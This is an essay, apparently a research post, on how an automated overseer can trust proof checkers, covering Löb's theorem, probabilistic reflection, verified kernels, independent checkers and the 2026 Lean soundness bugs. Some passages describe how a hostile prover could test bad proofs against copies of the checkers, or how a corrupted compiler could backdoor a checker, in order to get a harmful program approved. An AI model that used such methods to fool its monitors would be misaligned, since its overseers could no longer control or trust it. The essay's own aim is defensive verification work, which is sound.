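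This arrangement is practical, but the old overseer stays in charge. As with a fixed checker, its rule for acting never changes, and the designers would have to make sure that b has no other way to act on the server. Weaver notes that for a system that modifies itself, the restriction could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

### Grounded Arithmetic

Bobrow, Ford and Milenković (2025), in *Have a thing?*, change the rules of logic so that a definition may refer to itself without restriction, as a computer program may. Their rules allow the liar sentence, L, to be defined as "not L", which leads to a contradiction in classical logic because L must be true or false. In their system, Grounded Arithmetic, a proof can argue by cases on L only after establishing that L has a truth value. Establishing this would already require L to have one, so no proof can meet the condition.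 Srikanth and Ford (2026), in *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, use a proof assistant to prove that the liar sentence is a computation that never finishes.

Here "if p, then q" is shorthand for "not p, or q". To prove it, we must show that p has a truth value as well as derive q from p. This requirement blocks Löb's proof, which needs conditionals such as D3, Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ)), whose first half concerns a search that may never end.

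Ford's later system, Reflective Grounded Arithmetic (RGA), adds quantifiers that refer to the system's own proof search. In RGA, "for every n, φ(n)" is true when that search finds a proof of φ(n) with n left unspecified, and false when it refutes φ(n) for a particular number. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) reports that RGA, unlike Willard's theories, proves that addition and multiplication are always defined. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines a truth predicate for RGA inside RGA, which Tarski's theorem rules out for classical systems. Whenever RGA proves a formula, it also proves that the formula is true.

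That result covers each proved formula separately. To derive a single sentence stating consistency, Ford's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic* (2026) adds a rule called adoption. According to Artemov, this rule turns RGA into a strictly stronger system, RGA⁺. He compares it to a rule that lets Peano Arithmetic infer "for every n, φ(n)" when a computable function lists proofs of all the instances, and so derive Con(PA). If the consistency sentence concerns only RGA, moving to RGA⁺ is like moving from T to T + Con(T), and an overseer that reasons in RGA⁺ would still lack the same assurance about RGA⁺.

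RGA also can't prove Prov(φ) → φ for every φ. This conditional means "φ is unprovable, or φ is true", and whenever an "or" statement is true in RGA, a proof search will eventually find a true half. If RGA proved all these conditionals, a program could decide whether RGA proves a given φ by searching for the true half of its conditional. No program can decide this for every φ, because RGA can express every computation.

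An overseer could use RGA to check full proofs, since Ford has a machine-checked proof that RGA is sound. However, Ford also shows that some general statements have no truth value in RGA even though RGA proves every instance. A harmless program's safety claim could be one of these statements, so the overseer would have to refuse some programs for this new reason. Ford's further system in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) gives such statements truth values. It classifies its own Gödel sentence as a "fiction" that it can neither prove nor refute. Designers could add any finite number of true fictions as axioms without causing a contradiction, but they would still need some way to tell which fictions are true.

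*On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026) redefines "follows from" so that an arithmetic A supports Prov(φ) → φ, which says that if A proves φ, then φ holds. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for those φ it already proves. Support must therefore go beyond what A can derive, and a checker that recognises only proofs in A could not confirm everything A supports.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

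In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted the workshop where they worked on the idea, then announced their paper in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Their function P assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent, which means that theorems of T get 1 and that P(φ) = P(φ and χ) + P(φ and not χ) for all φ and χ. The language also has a symbol for P, so sentences can describe their own probabilities. The reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

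if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P therefore assigns probability 1 to arbitrarily tight bounds on its own values, but not necessarily to their exact values. A comment under *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* writes the first half of the principle with ≤ instead of <. That version fails because, if P(φ) is exactly ½, a and b can both be ½, and P would have to assign probability 1 to the claim that a number lies strictly between ½ and ½.

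Now let λ be a liar sentence equivalent to "P(λ) < ½".

- If P(λ) were less than ½, P would be certain of that, and so certain of λ. Then P(λ) would be 1.
- If P(λ) were greater than ½, P would be certain of that, and so certain that λ is false. Then P(λ) would be 0.

So P(λ) is exactly ½. P assigns probability 1 to P(λ) being within a millionth of ½, or within any other positive margin, but only probability ½ to P(λ) being below ½, so no contradiction follows.

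Löb's theorem implies that a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is a theorem. But for a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has probability greater than ½", the reflection principle allows one P to assign probability 1 and another to assign 0. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) arrived at a similar sentence while trying to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

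The proof that a suitable P exists looks for a function that correctly describes itself:

1. For each coherent function Q, let R(Q) be the set of coherent functions that describe Q correctly. Whenever a < Q(φ) < b, each function in R(Q) gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b".
2. R(Q) is never empty. We can interpret the symbol P as Q, then assign 1 to every sentence that is true under this interpretation and 0 to every other sentence.
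3. The average of two functions in R(Q) is also in R(Q).
4. If Q changes only slightly, a strict inequality such as a < Q(φ) < b still holds. So if a sequence of functions Q₁, Q₂, … approaches Q, and functions that describe them approach some limit, the limit describes Q.
5. A general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a function P that belongs to R(P).

The argument gives no way to compute P, because no program can compute it, even to within ¼. A program that did could separate the sentences T proves, which have probability 1, from those T refutes, which have probability 0, and this is impossible when T is consistent and includes arithmetic. No coherent function can be computed this closely, whether or not it satisfies the reflection principle.

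P can't fully endorse the principle either. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to G, a contradiction, so P(G) is 1. P therefore also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1". But the reflection principle and the coherence of P together rule out P(G) < 1, as just shown. So if P assigns probability 1 to its own coherence, it assigns probability 0 to its own reflection principle, although the principle is true.

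### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents a computable alternative. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them every day as it learns more theorems of T. It treats these probabilities as prices for bets on the sentences, and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities may be incoherent on any particular day, but they become coherent in the limit.

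The self-trust theorem concerns the relation between today's prices and later ones. Let φₙ be a sentence chosen on day n by an efficient procedure, let f(n) be a later day, and let p be a probability. In words, if we ask the inductor today how likely φₙ is, supposing that its price on day f(n) will be above p, the answer is at least about p. In symbols:

𝔼ₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ p · 𝔼ₙ(Iₙ)

Here 𝔼ₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Iₙ is 0 if the later price is at most p, rises steadily as that price goes from p to p + δ, for some small δ, and is 1 above that. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

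Iₙ rises gradually to handle liar sentences. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is at most p. If Iₙ had a sharp cutoff, a price just above p on that day would count as an endorsement of φₙ even though it makes φₙ false. Because Iₙ rises gradually, such a price counts for almost nothing.

### One safety claim before two overseers

By contrast, a classical overseer that adopts its own theory's reflection principle for Safe(h) will permit h, by Löb's theorem.

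A probabilistic overseer might use a logical inductor and permit a program when the price of its safety claim is above 0.99. T refutes Safe(h), so the price of Safe(h) approaches 0. The left side of the inequality can exceed this price only by an error that shrinks to zero, so it also approaches 0. The right side must then approach 0 too, and so must 𝔼ₙ(Iₙ). The overseer therefore comes to expect that it will not rate h as safe later, and self-trust gives it no reason to believe Safe(h).

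Self-trust provides useful information about a program a whose safety is still unsettled. Suppose the overseer assigns probability 0.6 to its later probability for Safe(a) being clearly above 0.99. It should then assign probability at least about 0.594 (0.6 × 0.99) to both this happening and a being safe. A classical overseer that expects to find a proof of Safe(a) tomorrow can't conclude anything similar from that expectation alone.

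The main limitation is that the theorem doesn't bound the error in this approximation on any particular day, so it gives no guarantee to an overseer that has to decide today. If someone replaced all the prices from the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor and the theorem would still hold.

Even with accurate prices, a threshold of 0.99 could allow a 1% risk for each program, and these risks add up over many approvals. The price also doesn't settle every case. For the program c, which is safe only if T is consistent, a Σ1-sound T can neither prove nor refute Safe(c). The price of Safe(c) then converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, and whether that number is above 0.99 depends on how the designers built the inductor.

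The self-trust theorem is also about the same inductor on a later day, which is an easier case than a successor with different code. The 2025 sketches by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport address the wider question of trust between probabilistic agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, study programs that can simulate and rewrite their own code, and prove that they are equivalent, in a specific sense, to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This equivalence doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Zhang and colleagues also find that practical self-improving systems have dropped the Gödel machine's requirement of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can rewrite its own orchestration code but uses external benchmarks to judge whether a change is an improvement.

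## Proving a proof checker correct

Every overseer so far has depended on a checker that accepts only real proofs. The checker is a program, and T can describe programs, so the designers can write the checker's correctness as a sentence of T and look for a proof of it. Let k be the checker, and let Acc(p, φ) be the formula "k accepts the text p as a proof of φ". The correctness claim is:

for every p and φ, if Acc(p, φ), then Prf(p, φ).

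### What T can prove about its own checker

T can prove this claim for a checker with reasonably clear code. Acc and Prf both describe finite computations. The proof shows, line by line through p, that any line k accepts is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and then that k compares the last line with φ. T can refute the claim for the faulty checker that skips this comparison. That checker accepts the text "0 = 0" as a proof of Safe(h), where h is the program that erases the backup at its first step, and T can verify that this text is not a proof of Safe(h).

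Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the claim's conclusion is Prf(p, φ), not φ. The claim concerns only whether k follows the rules of T, so a checker for an inconsistent theory can also be correct in this sense.

If k accepts exactly the proofs in T, the sentence "k never accepts a proof of a contradiction (⊥)" is equivalent to Con(T), which T can't prove if it is consistent. The designers could change k to reject any text whose last line is ⊥. T would then prove that k never accepts a proof of ⊥, but the backup would be no safer, because if T were inconsistent, the new k would still accept a proof of Safe(h).

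The correctness claim is a Π1 sentence, since a single wrongly accepted text would refute it. So if T is consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true. The designers can therefore relax the rule that the checker must stay fixed, and let the overseer replace k with a new checker once k has accepted a proof that the new one accepts only proofs in T. The overseer could then install a faster checker without the designers' approval, and they would still need to assume only that the first checker is correct and T is consistent. A checker for a stronger theory would still need their approval.

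Something other than k also has to check the first proof of k's correctness. ezyang (2011) points out in a blog post that anyone could write a trivial checker that always reports that it is correct. A program that accepts every text also accepts any supposed proof of its own correctness. For the same reason, the overseer shouldn't rely on k to approve a bug fix for k if the bug could have affected that approval.

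### Making every procedure produce a proof

In the third request, a proposer asks the overseer to accept the answers of a fast procedure F in place of full proofs. Boyer and Moore (1979), in *Metafunctions*, divide extensible theorem provers into two kinds. In one, a procedure added by a user must produce a full proof each time it runs. In the other, the user proves once that the procedure is sound, and it then runs without producing proofs.

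The model for the first camp is LCF, which Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Its programming language, ML, has a data type for theorems, and only the functions that implement the basic rules of the logic, called the kernel, can create values of that type. One such function takes the theorems φ → χ and φ and returns χ. Users can write procedures that search, guess or consult other programs, but a procedure has to call the kernel to return a theorem. A bug can make the procedure fail, but can't make it return something that isn't a theorem, so only the kernel and the software that runs it have to be correct.

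With this design, F must supply a proof of Safe(a) for each program a that it approves, which turns the third request into the simplest one. The designers don't have to verify F or even understand it, but the overseer is somewhat slower because F has to write out every proof in basic steps and the kernel has to check them.

Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, argues that critics exaggerated this loss. Finding a proof often takes far more work than writing it down. A program may search through millions of formulas before it finds a short proof, and only the short proof has to go through the kernel. Similarly, factorising a polynomial is hard, but multiplying the factors to check the answer is easy. Users can also prove one general theorem and apply it to many cases.

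Harrison tested a case he expected to be difficult, a method that relies on shared data structures to check large logical formulas. His LCF-style version was about 40 times slower than a direct one. Arithmetic with large numbers is also slow, because the prover derives each sum by logical steps instead of using the processor's addition. But Harrison knew of no useful procedure that the LCF design clearly made impractical.

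### Proving a procedure sound and skipping its proofs

Davis and Schwartz (1977), in a report that became a journal article in 1979, describe a checker that accepts new rules of inference. A new rule is a test R that examines a list of sentences and decides whether the last one follows from the others. The user submits R together with a proof in T of this justification:

for every list X, if R(X) holds and all the premises in X are provable, then the conclusion of X is provable.

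Once the checker has accepted the justification, each use of R counts as a single step. For example, a rule for algebra could accept any identity that a standard algorithm confirms, so one line replaces a long derivation. Davis and Schwartz conjectured that such rules would greatly shorten the proofs of many important theorems.

They proved that the new rules never let the checker accept a sentence that T couldn't already prove. Suppose a user has added one rule, R, and the checker uses it to derive φ from premises that T proves.

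1. By D1, T proves that each premise is provable.
2. T proves that R applies, by carrying out the test.
3. T proves the justification, because the checker accepted a proof of it.
4. From these, T proves Prov(φ).
5. If T is Σ1-sound, Prov(φ) is true, so φ has a proof in T.

Repeating the argument covers later rules. Step 5 is the reflection rule. It relies on an assumption that Davis and Schwartz call weak ω-consistency, which they note T can't prove. For a single new rule and a "never" property such as Safe(a), it is enough that Con₂ is true.

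A proof checker can accept an unsound rule even if its theory is consistent. PA⁺ proves that every sentence is provable in PA⁺, so an attacker could submit the rule "any sentence follows from any premises" to a checker for PA⁺, with a valid proof of its justification. The checker would add the rule and then accept Safe(h) in one step, which it would never have done without the rule.

The word "provable" in the justification must also refer to the checker as it was before the new rule. Harrison explains that the system is inconsistent if Prov covers proofs that themselves use the reflection rule. It then proves Prov(Prov(φ)) → Prov(φ) for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves Prov(φ), and the rule gives φ. The researchers behind Nuprl, a proof assistant descended from LCF, considered a version that numbers each use of the rule. If a proof that uses the rule contains a formalized proof that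 also uses it, the inner use must have a lower number, and as in descending trust, the numbers can't go down forever.

Boyer and Moore avoid the notion of provability. A user of their theorem prover writes a function that takes a formal expression as data and returns another expression. They state its correctness using a second function, MEANING, which takes an expression and values for its variables and returns the expression's value. For the expression x + y, with x = 5 and y = 6, MEANING returns 11. The prover runs the user's function only after proving that, for every expression and all values of its variables, the output has the same MEANING as the input.

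Their example, CANCEL, removes terms that occur on both sides of an equation. It turns

b + (c + (i + x)) = (a + (i + j)) + (k + x)

into b + c = a + (j + k). The first attempt to prove CANCEL correct revealed a bug. The function removed several copies of a term on one side against a single copy on the other, and so could turn a + a + b = a + c into b = c. The corrected function and its auxiliary functions take up 100 lines, and one of the two researchers needed less than a day to guide the prover through the proof.

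This method doesn't need the reflection rule, because the correctness theorem is about the values of expressions. Whenever the prover replaces an expression p with q, the theorem provides a recipe for an ordinary proof that p = q, so the prover can skip that proof without assuming anything new about the theory. MEANING covers only functions that the theory already had when Boyer and Moore introduced it, so it doesn't conflict with Tarski's theorem, which rules out a definition of truth for the whole language.

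The corresponding case for the overseer is an F for which T proves "if F approves a, then a is safe". If T proves only that the safety of a is provable whenever F approves a, the overseer needs the stronger assumption that Davis and Schwartz make.

### Is skipping proofs worth it?

Harrison doubted in 1995 that proving proof procedures correct was worth the effort. Boyer and Moore's was the only major theorem prover that had adopted a reflective method, and its users rarely used it. He expected the largest gains from procedures that modify arrays and shared data, but such code is especially hard to verify. The correctness theorem is also about a mathematical function, while the prover runs compiled code. In the programming language Boyer and Moore used, a sum that was too large silently wrapped around to a wrong number. They handled this with a special addition function that fails on overflow,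 and they justified the step to compiled code by careful informal argument.

Harrison also observes that a prover can't easily skip proofs and still produce a detailed log for another program to check. If F has skipped the proof, the backup server's log can contain only F's answer and the proof that F is sound, instead of the text p. Anyone checking the decision must then rerun F and trust the machine that runs it.

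Amin argues that reflection is worth revisiting because small trusted checkers now work at a practical scale, and large language models can now propose changes to a system together with proofs that the changes are acceptable. A gate checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model. In Amin's tower of interpreters, a changed interpreter runs without producing further proofs. But the Lean kernel still checks every proof, so the example doesn't show that a checker can safely skip any.

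If language models could write proofs with little human effort, that would answer Harrison's worry about the effort of verification. Amin's short paper demonstrates one working system but doesn't measure how often models find the required proofs or what those proofs cost. Better proof-writing would also help the LCF design, since F could then supply full proofs more often. For the backup server, the designers should therefore start with the LCF design and verify a procedure only when its full proofs are too slow.

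### How the main verification projects avoid the circle

Several groups have used proof assistants to verify proof checkers. A complete verification has to show that the code follows the rules of the logic and that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Proving consistency requires assumptions that go beyond the checker's own logic, and the projects differ in which assumptions they use.

Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, returned to the subject in 2006 with a proof about HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF style. Its kernel has ten basic rules and about 400 lines of code. Harrison described the kernel's functions inside HOL Light, gave every formula a meaning in terms of sets, and proved that the rules lead only to true formulas. He got around Gödel's second theorem in two ways:

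- He proved in ordinary HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. Without this axiom, every type of object can be a finite set, and one infinite set has room for all of them.
- He proved that full HOL is consistent in HOL with an additional axiom. The axiom provides a set larger than the set of natural numbers, such that the power set of anything smaller is also smaller. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

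The version without infinity is still useful because Harrison was mainly worried about the code that renames variables, where a bug would cause a contradiction whether or not the logic has an axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input x and return a different variable, also named x but of an unspecified type. If the kernel replaces the unspecified type with the type of the input, the two variables become the same, and the function returns its input. To prevent this, the kernel has to rename one of them first, and Harrison's proof shows that its method is correct.

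A bug in HOL Light could have let a false proof of these results through. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in this particular proof, and he notes that another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, can check HOL Light's proof logs. His model of the kernel also leaves out the rules for making definitions and simplifies some features of the programming language.

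Candle, a later version of HOL Light, has been proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The proof covers definitions and extends to the machine code. Candle runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The soundness proof assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists, which can't be proved in HOL4 without a new axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar built their reflection principle on the same formal description of HOL that Candle's proof uses.

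Milawa puts the idea of Davis and Schwartz into practice. Jared Davis's *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover* (2007) proposed starting from a simple proof checker and extending it with more powerful ones. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof that whatever the new one accepts is provable in the original logic. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL4 that Milawa accepts only true statements, including after such switches, and their proof covers the system down to its machine code. They didn't need an additional axiom, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's and can prove Milawa's Σ1-soundness, which Milawa can't prove itself.

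MetaRocq concerns Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. In Rocq's logic, each sentence is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so the program that checks types also checks proofs. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) wrote a type checker for the core of this logic in Coq and proved in Coq that it is sound. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) also proved that the checker accepts every correct input.

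These proofs assume normalisation, the property that simplifying any well-typed expression eventually ends. The project needs this assumption even to define the checker, because the checker simplifies expressions to compare them and Rocq allows only functions that always finish. Normalisation also implies that the logic is consistent, since any proof of a contradiction would simplify to one that can't be simplified further, and no such proof exists. By Gödel's theorem, Rocq therefore can't prove normalisation for its own full logic if that logic is consistent. *Coq Coq Correct!* describes the result as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base, because users still have to trust the theory but no longer have to trust the details of the type checker's code.

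Verification of Lean's checker is at an earlier stage. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It is 20% to 50% slower than the original C++ checker and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Carneiro had only begun to verify it, by formalizing Lean's rules and stating how the checker's functions relate to them. A proof that the code follows the rules need not show that the rules are consistent. Proving their consistency inside Lean would require an assumption that goes beyond Lean.

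F* is a programming language whose type checker can verify detailed claims about programs. In *Self-Certification*, a 2012 conference paper, Strub, Swamy and colleagues had the F* type checker check a proof of its own correctness. This alone would prove little, for the reason ezyang gives, so they used Coq to confirm the result independently. After that, users can rely on the F* checker without running Coq again. The name "self-certification" is slightly misleading, because the initial assurance comes from Coq.

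ezyang asks whether such a checker is open to a known attack on compilers, in which a corrupted compiler secretly inserts the same flaw into every new version of itself. A type checker can't insert anything into the programs it examines. But a corrupted one could still accept a corrupted replacement, which is why the check in Coq matters.

| Checker | What the proof shows | System used for the proof | What breaks the circle | State of the work |
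|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | A model of the kernel, without definitions, is sound | HOL Light | Removing the axiom of infinity, or adding an axiom about a larger set | Proof of concept (2006), which Candle extends |
| Milawa | The machine code accepts only true statements | HOL4 | A stronger logic | Complete (2014) |
| Candle | The machine code produces only theorems that hold in the set-theoretic meaning of HOL | HOL4 | The assumption that a large enough universe of sets exists | Complete (2022) |
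| MetaRocq | The type checker accepts exactly the correct inputs | Rocq | The assumption of normalisation | Soundness (2020) and completeness (2024) proved |
| Lean4Lean | No full correctness theorem in the 2024 paper | Lean | A consistency proof would need an assumption beyond Lean | Checker complete, verification begun (2024) |
| F* | The type checker follows the rules of F* | F*, with confirmation in Coq | Trust in Coq | Complete for the F* of 2012 |

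Work on MetaRocq has also covered turning a verified function into a runnable program. In the seminar slides *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq* (January 2025), Arends presents the type checker alongside a 2024 paper on verified translation from Coq to the programming language OCaml. Such a translation addresses the gap that Boyer and Moore bridged by informal argument.

The backup server's designers have an easier task than most of these projects had if they take Peano Arithmetic as T, because HOL4's logic is much stronger than Peano Arithmetic. As with Milawa, they could prove in HOL4, without any new axiom, that the overseer's checker accepts only proofs in T and that every theorem of T is true. They could then justify installing the overseer, provided they trust HOL4's logic and the kernel that checked their proof.

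## Checking the same proof with independent programs

Designers who prove their checker correct in HOL4 still have to trust HOL4's kernel. Another precaution is to have several people write checkers for T separately, and let the overseer permit a program only if every checker accepts the same proof. A bug that makes one checker accept an invalid proof then does no harm unless the others accept it too. This protects against faulty checkers but not against an inconsistent T.

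### The de Bruijn criterion

A second program can check a proof only if the first program outputs the whole proof. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it outputs complete proofs that a small, separately written program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started the proof-checking project Automath in the late 1960s. The checker should be small so that one person can read all of it and another can write a replacement.

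*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text from Peano Lab, contrasts this approach with the LCF design, in which a theorem is a protected value inside a running program. In Lean and Rocq, the search procedures instead build a certificate that users can print, store and recheck later. Neither design guarantees soundness, because the final checker can contain a mistake.

The backup server's overseer meets the criterion already, because each proposer sends a complete text p. Lean needs an extra step because a Lean file can run code while Lean processes it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, an essay by two formal-methods practitioners, points out that such a file can change what the word "theorem" means or write to the disk. For proofs from a hostile source, Lean's manual therefore recommends a tool called comparator, and it names "unaligned AI" as one case that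 calls for it. The tool works in four steps:

1. The user writes the statement to be proved, in a trusted environment.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which is meant to keep any hostile code away from the rest of the machine.
3. It exports the proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof is of the user's statement, and checks it again with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both.

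Lean's documentation for comparator lists what the user has to assume, including that the sandbox works and that Lean's kernel is correct. If the user also turns on Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. A Lean (2026) slide presentation from June gives another reason to have several kernels: when two of them disagree about a proof, the disagreement reveals a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

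### Corrupted compilers

Reading a checker's source code doesn't show what the running program does, because a compiler has translated it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserts a secret password into the login program when the compiler translates it, and the other inserts both additions into any new version of the compiler. The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that source finds nothing wrong, but if the corrupted compiler is used to compile it, the new compiler is corrupted too.

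The same attack works on a proof checker. A corrupted compiler could recognise the checker's source and add an instruction to accept any text that starts with a certain phrase. A proof that the source code is correct would still be valid, but it would not apply to the program that runs. The proofs for Milawa and Candle avoid this problem because they cover the machine code.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published an answer called diverse double-compiling. Suppose someone has built compiler A by compiling its source code with A itself, and we want to know whether the resulting binary matches the source. To check this, we need a second compiler, B, from somewhere else.

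1. Compile A's source with B. The result, A₁, should behave as A's source prescribes, although its machine code differs from A's because B translates in its own way.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A₁, to get A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with the original binary of A, bit by bit.

If A faithfully implements its source, then A and A₁ implement the same source, so they produce identical output from identical input, and A₂ matches A. If A has Thompson's additions and B doesn't, A₂ lacks them and differs from A. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. B can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates A's source correctly and doesn't contain matching additions.

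Wheeler's test shows only that a binary matches its source, so it can't reveal a mistake in the source. Running two checkers with different source code, built by different compilers, can reveal both a mistake in the source and a binary that doesn't match it. It is also simpler, because we only have to compare the checkers' verdicts. But the checkers can agree on a wrong verdict if they share a fault, or if a single text triggers a different fault in each.

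### An illustration: one in a million

As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both accept only one bad proof in a million. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails on a bad proof the first has accepted. If the second checker accepts a tenth of those proofs, the joint rate is one in ten thousand. If both contain exactly the same bug, the joint rate is one in a thousand, because the second checker catches none of the bad proofs that the first accepts.

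Even the best of these figures holds only if bad proofs arrive at random. A prover that wants to get a harmful program past the overseer can test bad proofs on its own copies of both checkers and submit only one that both accept, which is then certain to pass the overseer's check. At a millisecond per attempt, a million random attempts take about 17 minutes, and a prover that studies the checkers' code may need far fewer. Two checkers protect the overseer from such a prover only if no bad proof passes both, or if the prover can't find one that does.

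### The kernel errors of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people using language models found several errors in Lean's kernel that allowed a proof of a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which led to the release of Lean 4.32.1 on 22 July. According to the release notes, an attack had to run inside the same process as the kernel, where hostile code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not affected.

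The next one did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on reflection in HOL4 and co-authored Candle, published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. This unsolved conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and Nanoda accepted the disproof.

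*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's developers, describes two unrelated errors. Lean's kernel skipped a check that Nanoda made, and Nanoda skipped a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported the error in Nanoda, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so only an out-of-date version of Nanoda accepted the disproof. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

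Kumar had used AI to produce the disproof. He believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean error had simply become available.

Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with twelve changes to the kernel. Lean's notes classify five of them as fixes for soundness errors, including the two from July. Two of the five errors could affect people who used comparator without an external checker.

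The notes for Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe three more ways to derive a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. The table lists the five errors for which the release notes credit a finder.

| Version with the fix | Finder | Kind of error | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | A missing check on variables in one kind of definition | Comparator was unaffected |
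| 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | A missing type check on unused parameters | Nanoda didn't have this error, but an older version accepted the disproof because of another. Lean4Lean had the same error as Lean |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI models | Stored results that made an answer depend on earlier questions | Nanoda and the new lean-inductive-models caught both known exploits |
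| 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI models | An incomplete test of whether an expression is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean doesn't have the error |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI models | An overflowing memory counter | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

A false proof can also pass without any error in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 marked a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The cause was a fault in a function that splits strings, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review method. Version 4.34.0 contains two fixes for this function, including one for a mismatch between its mathematical definition and the code that runs.

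### Where shared errors come from

In July, Lean4Lean had the same error as Lean's kernel because its author had ported the relevant part from that kernel. A program written in a different language isn't independent if its author copied the reasoning. People writing Lean checkers find it hard to avoid copying because Lean's exact rules are partly defined by what the official kernel accepts, a problem described in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* Two people can work independently only if they have a written specification to start from.

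Independently written checkers can also get the same wrong answer if they rely on the same faulty software. The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, which any checker written in Lean uses. Lean 4.34.0 requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

Lean's Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers, shows how hard it is to count independent ones. In late 2026 it listed 36 checkers, in languages from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and TeX, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel, Nanoda and Lean4Lean rejected all 97. Six other checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which tests a rule for nested data types. Two of the six are a slow and a fast version of one program. Two more share a name, but one is written in Rust and the other in Fortran. The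 remaining two have no obvious connection to the others. Some parts of the rules are probably easy to get wrong, so separate authors make mistakes in the same places.

Independent checkers are fast enough to run alongside the official kernel. Checking mathlib took about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 with Nanoda and about one with the fastest checker.

### Did the design work?

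The record supports a favourable reading. The false disproof needed two separate errors, and an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs current. All three routes closed in September required deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to mathematicians checking their own work. Lean's developers learned of those three routes from Selsam's reports, not from an attack.

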